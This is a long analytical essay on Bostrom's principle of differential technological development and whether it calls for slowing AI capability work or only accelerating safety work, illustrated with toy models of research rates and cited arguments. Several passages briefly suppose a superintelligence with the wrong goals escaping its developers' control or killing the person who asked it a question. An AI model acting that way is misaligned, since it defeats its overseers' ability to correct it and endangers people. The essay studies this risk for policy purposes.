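# Does differential technological development call for slowing dangerous AI, or only for speeding up safety?

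## The principle and what Bostrom wrote about slowing

Differential technological development (DTD) is the principle that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on events that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

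The principle's most disputed application today is to artificial intelligence. AI research divides roughly into capability work, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety work, which makes them controllable or limits the harm they can do. Designing a better training algorithm is capability work, and finding out whether a trained system pursues the goals its developers intended is safety work. The worry behind the division is that people might be unable to correct a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than they are in almost all domains, if it had the wrong goals.

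Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two early writers on the subject, applied Bostrom's idea to AI. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, they recommended that progress on AI safety outpace progress on AI capability, so that safe superhuman AI comes before arbitrary superhuman AI. They called this "differential intellectual progress" because some of what they thought safety required, such as answers in decision theory and value theory, is not technology in the ordinary sense.

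"Outpace" refers to the ratio of the speed of safety work to the speed of capability work. Speeding up safety work or slowing capability work would raise that ratio, so it is unclear from the ratio alone whether DTD calls for slowing AI or whether a larger safety effort would satisfy it. Bostrom's 2002, 2014 and 2019 texts on the principle all bear on the answer but don't settle it.

### Why order matters if everything arrives anyway

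A common objection to slowing a technology is that somebody else will build it. Bostrom calls this the futility objection in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his example, a policymaker wants to cut funding for a field because of what might grow out of it. The researchers protest that a feasible technology will be developed whatever she does, and that the more powerful it promises to be, the more certain it is that someone will pursue it.

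Bostrom points out that researchers almost never use the same argument against raising their field's budget, by saying that foreign laboratories would do the work anyway. He suspects self-serving bias, but also offers a more respectable explanation. Suppose a technology gives a small benefit to the country that develops it and imposes a larger harm on the whole world. If the harm will come whatever one country does, even a fairly altruistic person might decide that their country should at least collect the benefit.

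He then concedes most of what the objection depends on. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he had set out the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, short-term research priorities don't change which capabilities people eventually obtain. A neglected capability turns up later by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false, either because some physically possible technology is too hard to build even after indefinite effort or because people could build it but never do. The conjecture also covers only what people will be able to do, not whether they will use a capability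 or for what.

Bostrom gives two reasons why someone can accept the conjecture and still reject the futility objection. First, development might cease before it is complete, for example because of an existential catastrophe. Second, even if every capability does arrive, it matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and funding and other policies can change all three.

Bostrom (2019) sharpened the second reason in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argues that scientists who say somebody else would make the discovery anyway overlook that their own work brings the date forward at least a little. If it didn't, the work would be a waste of money. He adds that a shift of one month could matter if the dangerous technology carries a significant risk each month until people have built and deployed a defence.

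As an invented example, if a dangerous technology arrives 24 months before the defence against it, and the risk during that gap is 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through is 0.99 to the power of 24, or about 78.6 percent. Delaying the dangerous technology by one month, while the defence arrives on the same date, raises the chance to about 79.4 percent, although both technologies still exist at the end. If the defence came first, there would be no gap to get through, which is why the order of arrival matters so much in Bostrom's argument.

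This is a fairly modest claim, because it requires only that a technology's arrival date can change, not that anyone can stop the technology for good.

### Section 9.4 of the 2002 paper

Bostrom defines the principle in five paragraphs near the end of the 2002 paper, beginning with bans. He writes that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent its development. He limits this claim to a world of many autonomous powers with limited surveillance, and to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. Under those conditions, nobody could make a ban completely watertight.

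How much that matters depends on the technology. Bostrom thinks rules that some people break may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be the end with destructive nanobots. These were then hypothetical microscopic machines that would copy themselves in the natural environment.

Bostrom introduces differential technological development only after ruling out a perfect ban. He says people can still affect how fast technologies develop and potentially the order in which they arrive. He defines the policy as an attempt to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to "accelerate implementation" of beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

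The definition includes slowing and puts it first. A ban aims to keep a technology from ever existing and, for the worst technologies, fails if one party defects. Slowing aims only to delay the technology, and it can partly succeed. A measure that nine laboratories out of ten obey may still cause a delay, depending on how far ahead the tenth is. Bostrom expresses doubts about bans, but in the next paragraph he proposes slowing as half of the alternative, so those doubts are not a reason to give up on slowing.

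Bostrom may also have given up on bans too quickly. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds section 9.4 too dismissive of them, and compares bans to locks, which benefit people even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen adds that opponents of nuclear power never stopped it as a whole, but plausibly stopped or long delayed certain types by making them expensive to develop. If that is right, public hostility can reduce a technology's commercial potential, and a slowdown can become close to a ban without any law prohibiting the technology.

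Bostrom's conditions also fit AI less well than one might expect. He was writing about technologies that need no large plants, but the most capable AI systems depend on very large numbers of advanced chips. Nielsen mentions that one company, ASML, has a de facto monopoly on the advanced photolithography used to make such chips, and that the United States pressed it in 2018 to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that competitors would find ASML's lead surprisingly hard to replicate. A ban on advanced AI could still be evaded, but slowing AI looks less hopeless than slowing something a small group could build from common materials.

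Bostrom gives two examples of the principle. One is nanotechnology, where he thinks defences should be in place before many independent powers acquire offensive capabilities, because a secret shared by many parties is very hard to keep from spreading further. Earlier in the paper, he had argued that a destructive nanobot looked considerably easier to build than a global defence against it, so by default the two would arrive in the wrong order. In this example he specifies the right order but not how to achieve it.

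In his biotechnology example, Bostrom wants more research into vaccines, medicines against viruses and bacteria, protective equipment, and tools for detecting pathogens and diagnosing infections. He also wants to delay the development and spread of biological weapons "as much as possible". He does not treat vaccines as a substitute for this delay, and elsewhere in the paper he explains why one might not want to rely on them. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and about half of the vaccinated ones. He writes that there is no guarantee that defence will keep pace with offence.

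It helps that vaccine research and weapons research are mostly separate projects done by different people. Bostrom says less about work that serves both offence and defence. In his view, developments that advance both equally are neutral for security unless responsible countries make them, in which case they are an advantage.

In the same section of the 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting". He acknowledged its dangers, and earlier in the paper he had described a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. But he argued that humanity would have to face those dangers eventually anyway, while an early superintelligence would reduce other risks. It could advise on policy, and it would speed up nanotechnology so much that the dangerous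 interval between destructive nanobots and adequate defences would shrink. Developing nanotechnology first, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer. He made one exception, for the case where it matters that superintelligence come from copying human brains into computers, which nanotechnology would make easier.

His ranking of risks probably explains much of this. He listed the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct in rough order of probability and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that the world is a simulation that somebody shuts down. If nanobots are the main danger, a technology that helps against them is protective.

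Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as DTD, and wonders how much such judgments just reflect which danger the public is discussing at the time. Nielsen also notes a gap in the argument, since superintelligence would make the situation worse if it helped the builders of nanobots more than the builders of defences. Yet Nielsen has come to find it at least plausible that using superintelligence to build protections may be essential, so the 2002 position is still relevant.

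### The later texts: 2014 and 2019

The formula that most people now quote comes from chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. There Bostrom calls for retarding the "development" of dangerous and harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and accelerating the development of beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks posed by nature or by other technologies. He repeated this wording in 2019 and credited it to the 2002 paper, although the 2002 definition has "implementation" instead of "development" in both places.

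The change from "implementation" to "development" could matter. "Implementation" suggests putting a technology to use, so one could retard it by controlling deployment without restricting research, whereas "development" includes research. But the 2002 text already covered more than deployment, since the sentence before the definition is about the rate of development and the biotechnology example is about delaying the development of weapons. The change looks to me more like a clarification than a change of mind. It rules out a narrow reading of the slowing half that the original definition alone would have allowed.

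The application to AI changed much more. Bostrom still held in 2014 that superintelligence should come before other dangerous technologies such as advanced nanotechnology, because it would reduce their risks but not vice versa. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would face its risk and then the risk of superintelligence, instead of the risk of superintelligence alone. He wrote that this could favour haste even if superintelligence were the riskiest technology of all.

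He then pointed out that this argument assumes superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk from superintelligence is 30 percent and the risk from nanotechnology is 10 percent. The total risk is 30 percent if superintelligence comes first and 37 percent if nanotechnology does (10 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 90). But if the extra years reduce the risk from superintelligence to 20 percent, the slower path, with nanotechnology first, has a total risk of 28 percent and is safer.

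Bostrom saw "several quite strong reasons" to expect such a decline over several decades, mainly that researchers would have longer to work on the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligence safe for the people who build it. He also hoped that international cooperation and the general quality of human judgment would improve. He therefore concluded that "it could still be preferable to slow the development of superintelligence", and he saw a very strong consideration against its arriving extremely early.

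Bostrom's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of risk. State risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, accumulates with each year spent in a vulnerable condition. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from going through a change once. Going through it faster does not reduce the risk much, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. He judged the existing level of existential state risk to be low, so he thought a decade's delay would add little risk and might leave humanity much better prepared for the transitions ahead. He returned to the timing of superintelligence in a 2026 paper.

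The same chapter uses computer hardware as a test case. Faster progress in chips brings machine intelligence sooner, leaving less time for the control problem. It also lets people build powerful systems by brute force, with less skill and less understanding of the result. And it makes a sudden jump more likely, because the first successful program may have far more computing power available than it needs. One of the considerations on the other side is that a faster jump might leave a single decision-making power in charge, which could settle later conflicts. On balance, Bostrom tentatively judged faster hardware progress undesirable from what he calls the impersonal standpoint, which counts everyone equally whenever they live, including people who may never exist.

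Bostrom wrote that it seemed difficult to have much leverage over the rate of hardware progress, and that efforts should probably go elsewhere. He separated the question of whether slower progress would be better from the question of whether anyone can do much about it, which people often confuse.

He also did not think that slower is better on every moral view. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century by default, and a superintelligence that went well could almost certainly extend their lives indefinitely. On that view, he wrote, the personal benefit of its arriving in time probably outweighs any added existential risk from hurrying. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, adds a limit to this argument. Once people have a reasonable chance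 of very long lives within their own lifetimes, they too have a great deal to lose from a catastrophe, and should be careful about trading safety for speed. Still, two people can accept every factual claim in chapter 14 and disagree about slowing AI because they disagree about whose interests count.

In 2019 Bostrom applied the principle more broadly in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers the possibility that some invention will, by default, devastate civilisation. Restricting technological development is one of four responses he discusses. He rejects giving up technology in general as unrealistic, and so harmful that success would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more open to limited restrictions. For example, he would discourage research into laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could lower the barriers to nuclear weapons and, at best, make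 nuclear power slightly cheaper.

Bostrom extended the principle to risks that are devastating but not existential, and his advice was more specific than before. He urged researchers, funders, entrepreneurs, regulators and legislators not to work on laser isotope separation, biological weapons or forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own. He also urged them to think twice before advancing enabling tools such as DNA synthesis machines, and to boost disease monitoring and methods for detecting secret weapons programmes. Much of the slowing he recommended consists of declining to help, which requires no power over anyone else, though regulators and legislators could do more.

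Bostrom also described limits to the principle. A little extra time helps when a protection is on the way, but it doesn't solve cases where protection is far harder to build than the weapon, or where attackers keep the advantage even once technology is mature.

The instruction is nearly the same across the three texts, but the sorting of technologies into dangerous and protective changes. The texts first treat superintelligence as something to promote, and later as something it might be better to delay. Nielsen considers this kind of sorting a major problem for the whole idea and gives further cases. A missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts thought the one Ronald Reagan proposed would make an American first strike more likely. Bostrom counted surveillance as risk-reducing in 2002, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. I think this problem weakens the principle less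 for AI than for most technologies, because almost anyone would consider a system that might escape its developers' control dangerous. Still, somebody has to make a new judgment for each line of work.

### Three readings

People who cite these texts in arguments about AI have drawn three different conclusions from them.

Bostrom's principle can be read as requiring us both to slow dangerous technologies and to speed up protective ones. His definition joins "retard" and "accelerate" with "and", and in his biotechnology example he asks for both vaccines and a delay to weapons. On this reading, someone who funds safety research while helping to push capabilities forward as fast as possible follows one half of the principle and works against the other. The reading is right if each half does something that the other cannot.

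The principle can be satisfied either by slowing dangerous AI or by speeding up safety. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that one could judge a policy by how much "differential advantage" it gives to the desired technologies, and in 2019 he described the aim as slowing risky technologies relative to protective ones. If only the order of arrival matters, the two approaches are means to the same end, and it makes sense to choose whichever is easier. That conclusion depends on whether delaying a dangerous technology by a year is worth as much as getting a protective one a year sooner.

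On one reading, only the speeding half of the principle is practicable. The evidence for this is Bostrom's pessimism about bans and his remark about the lack of leverage over hardware. Several later restatements of the principle also leave slowing out. On this reading slowing could still help, but the question is what people can achieve, and what they would have to give up, in a world where many companies and governments want the technology. Bostrom himself did not rule out slowing. In 2002 he defended even pre-emptive force against states that refused to regulate the most dangerous nanotechnology, so he can't have thought restraint hopeless in every case. Whether it is hopeless for AI depends on what a slowdown would involve and who would have to agree to it.

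## When slowing the danger and speeding the protection have the same effect

In the simplest model of the problem, delaying a dangerous technology by a year is worth exactly as much as getting the protection a year sooner. Suppose that AI systems must gain K units of capability before they become dangerous, and that capability work adds c units a year. Protecting people against such systems takes S units of safety work, and researchers complete s units a year. The danger then arrives after K/c years and the protection after S/s years. The protection is in time if S/s is no greater than K/c, which rearranges to

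s/c ≥ S/K.

The left side is the relative rate of the two kinds of work, and the right side depends only on how large the two jobs are. Because s and c appear only as a ratio, doubling s helps exactly as much as halving c.

In an example with invented numbers, a dangerous AI capability takes K = 10 units of work, done at c = 2 units a year, and the safety work needed to protect against it takes S = 8 units, done at s = 1 unit a year. The danger arrives in year 5, when researchers have finished only 5 of the 8 units of safety work. For the protection to be ready in time, the relative rate s/c must rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Researchers could achieve this by raising s to 1.6, which finishes the safety work in year 5, or by cutting c to 1.25, which delays the danger until the safety work finishes in year 8.

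| Case | c | s | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Safety work done when the danger arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 1 | year 5 | year 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Faster safety work | 2 | 1.6 | year 5 | year 5 | 8 of 8 |
| Slower capability work | 1.25 | 1 | year 8 | year 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Some of each | 1.6 | 1.28 | year 6.25 | year 6.25 | 8 of 8 |
| Both at half speed | 1 | 0.5 | year 10 | year 16 | 5 of 8 |

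The safety margin is the same wherever the relative rate is 0.8, but advanced AI arrives anywhere from year 5 to year 8. Someone who cares only about the order of arrival has no reason to prefer one of these routes, but someone who thinks three more years without advanced AI would be harmful, or valuable in themselves, does. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is about whether such a delay is good or bad.

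Nobody knows K or S for AI, or even has good units for them, so the required ratio is uncertain. Any rise in the relative rate still improves the odds that the protection comes first, and a given rise improves them equally whether it comes from a higher s or a lower c.

Slowing the danger and speeding the protection are not exactly equivalent when the protection still isn't ready in time. Raising the safety rate s to 1.25 or cutting the capability rate c to 1.6 gives a relative rate of 0.625 either way, and leaves 1.75 units of safety work unfinished when the danger arrives. Faster safety work finishes those units sooner, so the unprotected gap lasts 1.4 years, compared with 1.75 years if capability work is slowed instead. At a risk of 1 percent a month, the chance of surviving the gap is about 84.5 percent with faster safety work and 81 percent with slower capability work. So at the same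 relative rate, speeding up safety has a small advantage if people can survive for a while without the protection, but none if an unprotected arrival is fatal at once.

The bottom row of the table shows that slowing everything indiscriminately may not reduce the danger. Halving both rates doubles the wait and leaves the same 3 units undone. In practice, though, a general slowdown would probably change the ratio between them too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) makes a version of this argument about economic growth. If AI will arrive when the world economy reaches a certain size, the speed of growth matters only through how much wisdom the world gains for each unit of growth. The essay suggests that slower growth yields more, by analogy with crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly. The analogy is weak, and the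 essay also notes that slower growth might have the opposite effect by causing wars, which might lead to an AI arms race.

The point is clearer for chips, which both kinds of work use. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* presents a formal model in which, when the competing developers are identical, cheaper computing power leads to more safety if and only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance. More expensive computing power therefore leads to more safety when a given increase in spending on both raises performance more than safety. In the example, suppose capability work is proportional to chips while safety work grows only with their square root. Halving everyone's chips then cuts c to 1 and s to about 0.71, and researchers finish 7.1 of the 8 units in time instead of 5. With the two assumptions swapped, they finish only 3.5. So whether a tax on chips counts as differential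 depends on how the returns to scale of safety and capability work compare, which nobody has measured well.

### What it costs to change each rate

The model treats s and c alike, but one may take much less effort to change than the other. Safety is the smaller field, so a given number of people makes a larger proportional difference there.

In 2022 Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez argued for the opposite priority in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022). Delaying advanced AI by a year, they pointed out, gives every safety researcher an extra year, including the best ones, who they thought might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median. They wanted 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers to work on buying time, against the 20 percent or so they thought were doing it. (Alignment research is the part of safety work that tries to make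 AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.)

A commenter called Linch replied with a rough estimate that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 30,000 people trying to advance AI capabilities. By this naive comparison, efforts to buy time are on average 100 times less efficient than alignment research, and only someone with an unusual talent for them should attempt them.

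These are guesses from 2022, but they show how the cost argument works. If output is proportional to staff, raising s by 60 percent takes 180 new safety researchers. Cutting c by 37.5 percent, which has the same effect on the relative rate, means removing 11,250 people from capability work. Persuading people to switch from capability to safety does both at once, but it hardly changes the number needed. About 177 people switching would have the same effect as 180 new recruits, because losing 177 people barely slows a field of 30,000.

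Both sides of this exchange can be right about the arithmetic. One of 300 safety researchers does 1/300 of the field's work in a year. If that person works on delay instead, the field loses nothing overall as long as advanced AI arrives 1/300 of a year later, or about 29 hours. That is a short delay, but to cause it by headcount alone, the person would have to keep 100 capability researchers idle for the whole year, which is Linch's factor of 100.

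They disagree about whether there are better ways to slow capabilities than changing headcount. Larsen and colleagues had in mind measures such as a test that reveals dangerous behaviour and leads a company to hold a model back, or an agreement among companies to publish fewer capability advances. One test result could hold up thousands of people. If such measures exist and work, the size of the capability field is no longer the main obstacle. Otherwise, adding to safety work is clearly better.

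Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written a good deal on AI risk, compares policies by how much political capital they use rather than how many staff. He told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that an early pause would be "quite far down the list" of things he would ask of policymakers. He thinks such a pause would probably be bad on its merits. Even if it were good, he expects it would achieve less for the political capital it used than intense alignment work or government supervision of companies that cut corners.

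Anders Sandberg's book chapter *Differential Technology Development: Speeding up to slow down disasters?* gives further reasons to expect that speeding up safety work is easier than slowing dangerous work. Young research fields often learn a lot from their first investigations and need more and more effort later, so they respond strongly to new money. Sandberg also notes that research follows funding readily, perhaps too readily, whereas researchers resist any threat to cut it. An exception that could matter for AI safety is a technology with an S-shaped curve, which needs significant investment before it improves much, so a small early addition would achieve little.

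Sandberg's most interesting reason is about how many people have to agree. If any one of many actors can build a harmful technology, and each sometimes misjudges it, the chance that somebody builds it by mistake grows with the number of actors. He calls this the unilateralist curse. The same mechanism helps with protective technology, because one funder who judges correctly is enough. If each of ten funders has a 20 percent chance of backing a useful safety project, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent. But if each of ten companies has a 90 percent chance of holding back from a dangerous project, the chance that all ten do is only 35 percent. This comparison fits a ban better than a slowdown, though, because a slowdown can partly succeed.

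Sandberg's review of past restrictions suggests when lowering c would be practical. Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, few people want it, and a single body makes the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap facilities, the incentives are strong, or many parties are involved. Export controls on encryption in the 1990s failed largely because code spreads so easily. Controls on nuclear weapons did better, although the basic secrets got out, because governments could restrict materials and key components. AI fails most of Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban. Training the largest models requires large plants, as making nuclear weapons does, but a finished model is a file that people can copy, and the demand for it is enormous.

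He adds that none of the bans were fully effective, but that bans affect research and commercial development more than the technologies themselves, because researchers mostly work openly in organisations that try to obey the law. That is a reason to be less pessimistic about slowing a technology than about banning it.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

So far, we have assumed that 60 percent more safety researchers produce 60 percent more safety work. Research rarely scales like that, because people duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results. If output grows with the square root of staff, working 60 percent faster takes 1.6² = 2.56 times the staff. The 300 researchers become 768, so the field needs 468 recruits instead of 180. The same rule also makes slowing harder. Cutting c by 37.5 percent now means removing about 18,300 of the 30,000 people in capability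 work, because those who leave first contribute least. Even with diminishing returns, lowering c means moving 39 times as many people as raising s, down from 62 times.

Slowing and speeding stop being equivalent when some of the safety work has to happen in sequence. Suppose one part takes six years because each step needs the result of the one before. The danger in the example arrives in year 5, and raising s is not enough, since hiring more people cannot shorten that sequence. Capability work has to slow to 10/6 units a year or less (about 1.67), so that the danger arrives no earlier than year 6. If s also rises to about 1.33, the rest of the safety work finishes in year 6 as well. Slowing alone would have required a three-year delay, and speeding up safety work reduces that to one year. Under these conditions, Bostrom's "and" does call for both.

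Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, made this argument in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). In his toy model, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years because their steps must be done in order. If advanced AI is 26 years off, there is just enough time. Soares writes that bringing it two years closer is a death sentence, even if researchers get all 900 person-years of the other work in exchange, because the 25-year pieces can no longer be finished.

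Soares was answering researchers who say their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more. They have a good case if the measure is the relative rate of progress. If safety work is moving at half the speed of capability work, a project that adds two units of safety for each unit of capability raises the ratio of safety to capability. Soares replies that this count leaves out time, which is scarce. He argues that many people working in parallel could have done most of the added safety work later, but the time the project uses up can't be replaced.

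Soares thinks that studying the behaviour of existing AI systems can mostly be done in parallel, since many people can make observations at once. He thinks work that needs new concepts for thinking about minds and optimisation must mostly be done in sequence. He compares it to general relativity, or to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, where somebody had to spend years rethinking the basic ideas. In some fields, he thinks, a new generation had to grow up with flawed concepts before anyone saw past them. These are analogies, and his figure of 25 years is illustrative. The conclusion about shortening timelines depends heavily on whether safety work includes any such long sequence.

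Commenters on the post disputed that assumption. One noted that all of his examples come from theory and mathematics, which are unusually sequential, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal when a country at war assigns many more people to it. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would look like even in principle. A third thought the model holds if success requires a complete theory of alignment, but perhaps not if rough practical methods are good enough for the systems people are about to build.

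Sandberg's chapter gives an example from the engineering end of this range. Quantum computers, once powerful enough, will be able to break most current encryption. Cryptographers have designed encryption that such computers cannot break, and organisations including Google and the US National Security Agency set out to deploy it in time. Both the threat and the test of a solution were specific. Sandberg says more generally that research is most likely to fix a problem when it improves an existing standardised technical core, and that entirely new tools may take too long or fail. Money can buy most of what is missing if alignment is more like designing a cipher, but if alignment needs entirely new tools, money may buy little until someone develops them.

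Another of Soares's commenters pointed out that capability work could also depend on ideas that must come one after another. If the next advances in AI depend on such ideas, research that adds to the parallel part of capability work doesn't bring the danger much closer, and Soares's complaint about it loses force. The commenter supposed Soares would answer that building unsafe advanced AI needs few new ideas, or none. The need to work in sequence favours slowing AI only if it limits safety work more than capability work.

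### When a safer substitute does the slowing

The model has one variable for protection, but protections work in different ways, and some act on c. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues proposed the principle as a tool for innovation policy in general, with climate change as their main precedent. They describe it as changing the relative timing of technologies to take advantage of risk-reducing interactions between them, which is close to the relative-rate model. They say it may be beneficial "to delay or halt risk-increasing technologies" as well as to advance the ones that reduce risk. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea but still includes both delaying and advancing technologies.

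Sandbrink and colleagues sort risk-reducing technologies by what each does to the dangerous one. A safety technology modifies it, a defensive technology lowers the risk without modifying it, and a substitute gives similar benefits with less risk. Sandberg, a co-author of their paper, gives examples in his chapter. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it changes the power plant. He counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the basic car alone, although one could just as well say that they modify it. Replacements for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer are substitutes.

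In the model, S covers both safety and defensive technologies, and it has to include getting people to use them. For example, the United States introduced permissive action links, which are coded locks on nuclear weapons, in the 1960s, but Sandberg reports that the armed forces resented them and lagged for years in fitting them, and that the codes may have been set to all zeros. Some protections also shift risk onto other people. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post, gives the examples of SUVs, which protect their occupants at the expense of people in smaller cars, and flood barriers that erode the neighbours' land.

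The two halves of the principle overlap when a beneficial technology can replace a dangerous one, because speeding up the first can also slow the second. Petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary without anyone having to restrict it. Solar power is a deliberate example. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total shipped, and Sandberg thinks that persistent investment in clean energy, which began when it was far too expensive to compete, is rapidly making it competitive with fossil fuels. A government that subsidised solar research sped up a beneficial technology, and if companies build fewer coal plants as a result, it also slowed a dangerous one.

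In the worked example, suppose that a safer kind of AI system draws away three eighths of the investment that would have gone into the dangerous kind, and that capability work slows in proportion. Then c falls from 2 to 1.25 and the danger arrives in year 8 instead of year 5, just as it would if a regulator had imposed the slowdown. Developing the safer system counts as speeding up protection, but it changes the dates in the same way as slowing the danger. It also causes the same delay, except that people who switch to the substitute get most of the benefits in the meantime. This makes it attractive to someone who wants AI to slow down but doubts that anyone can enforce a slowdown.

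A substitute works only if it displaces the dangerous technology. If investors pay for the safer system with new money, c stays at 2 and the danger still arrives in year 5. If the safer system also teaches developers how to improve the dangerous one, c goes up. A substitute can also bring new dangers. *The low‐carbon risk society*, a study of energy policy, lists twelve trade-offs of this kind for each of solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-saving building retrofits.

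Substitution is hard for AI because much of the commercial appeal of the most capable systems is their generality. Sandberg considers limiting what AI systems can do, as factories do when they keep industrial robots away from people. He finds that this suits only certain applications and rules out many of the most valuable ones, such as autonomous vehicles and open-ended question answering. Narrow systems could probably replace general ones without loss for some work, such as predicting protein shapes, but a company that wants one system to do everything would have little reason to buy them.

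## What a delay costs and what it buys

Slowing capability work and speeding up safety work can produce the same safety margin, but only slowing capability work delays advanced AI. In the worked example, advanced AI still arrived in year 5 when only safety work sped up, but arrived in year 8 when only capability work slowed. The choice between them depends on what people would lose by waiting three more years for advanced AI, and on whether the delay would have benefits besides more safety work.

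### Risk per year and risk per event

Bostrom distinguishes state risk, which builds up year by year, from transition risk, which comes from a single change. Waiting always adds state risk, but it reduces transition risk only if people use the time to prepare.

Suppose that everything other than AI has a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing an existential catastrophe, which is again an invented figure. The chance of getting through three years is 0.998 cubed, or 99.4 percent, so the slower route adds about 0.6 of a percentage point of risk. If both routes leave people equally well protected against AI, the faster one is better by that amount. But a delay only has to reduce the risk from AI by about that much to make up for the added risk. If more safety work is not an option, a three-year delay that cut the risk from AI from 10 percent to 9 would lower the total risk.

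Let p be the risk from AI if it arrives now and δ the yearly background risk. Another year of delay raises the chance of surviving both if it lowers p by more than δ × (1 − p), and reduces that chance if it lowers p by less. With a background risk of 0.2 percent and an AI risk of 30 percent, a year's delay helps if it lowers the AI risk by more than 0.14 percentage points.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese 2022) puts numbers on this comparison. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about 1 percentage point. For the state risks, McAleese used Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), which put the existential risk from nuclear war and from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 per century each, and all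 natural risks together at 1 in 10,000. The state risks add up to about 0.003 percent a year, some 300 times less than the reduction from a year of alignment research. McAleese concludes that if nothing else threatened humanity, people could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk.

Other transition risks limit how long a delay is worthwhile. Ord's risk estimates for engineered pandemics and other future technologies combine to about 8 percent this century, close to his 10 percent for AI. A long delay means facing these dangers without an aligned superintelligence's help. McAleese argues that if alignment research has diminishing returns, delay will eventually stop being worthwhile, because another year of research will reduce AI risk by less than the yearly chance that another technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, causes a disaster.

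McAleese doesn't say when delaying AI would start to add more risk than it removes. Spread evenly, an 8 percent risk per century from other technologies is about 0.08 points a year, a twelfth of the assumed gain from alignment research, so that point seems some way off. But the 1-point gain is a guess, and the other risks might be concentrated in a few decades. The conclusion about state risk would hold even if the guess were 100 times too high, but the conclusion about other technologies might not hold if it were 15 times too high. McAleese also points out that slowing the other dangerous technologies at the same time would keep the added risk from delaying AI low. Spending more on AI safety would not have that effect.

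### When faster progress is safer

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing technology in general probably makes people less safe. They assume that dangerous technologies already exist, so halting progress would not remove the risk. In their basic model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, which rises without limit. Some knowledge, such as how to build a nuclear weapon, raises the risk, and some, such as how to make vaccines, lowers it. Cumulative risk X is the yearly risk added up over all time, and the chance that humanity survives indefinitely is e^(−X).

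Their main step is to add up the risk over levels of technology instead of over dates. Each level contributes its yearly risk multiplied by the time people spend there, so moving through it faster reduces its contribution. For example, a level with a risk of 0.2 percent a year carries a total risk of about 9.5 percent if people take 50 years to pass through it, and about 4.9 percent if they take 25. If technology stops for good at a level with any yearly risk, catastrophe is eventually certain.

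Faster progress can still raise the risk over the next few years by bringing a dangerous stage forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore say that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology, while concern for the long term often isn't. Speed doesn't affect long-term survival if the cumulative risk is infinite whether progress is fast or slow, because nobody survives in either case.

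Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about speeding up everything together, which they call a "sector-neutral acceleration" in the earlier version of the paper. DTD instead calls for changing the speed of some technologies relative to others, so one can accept the result and still want AI to slow down while vaccines speed up.

The result also depends on how safety policy responds. If protective measures tighten on a schedule that doesn't depend on technology, faster technology can greatly increase the risk. In one of the paper's examples, safety measures tighten at a fixed pace, and the cumulative risk is finite if technology grows slowly enough but infinite if it grows faster. The worked example similarly assumes that researchers complete s units of safety work a year however fast capability work goes.

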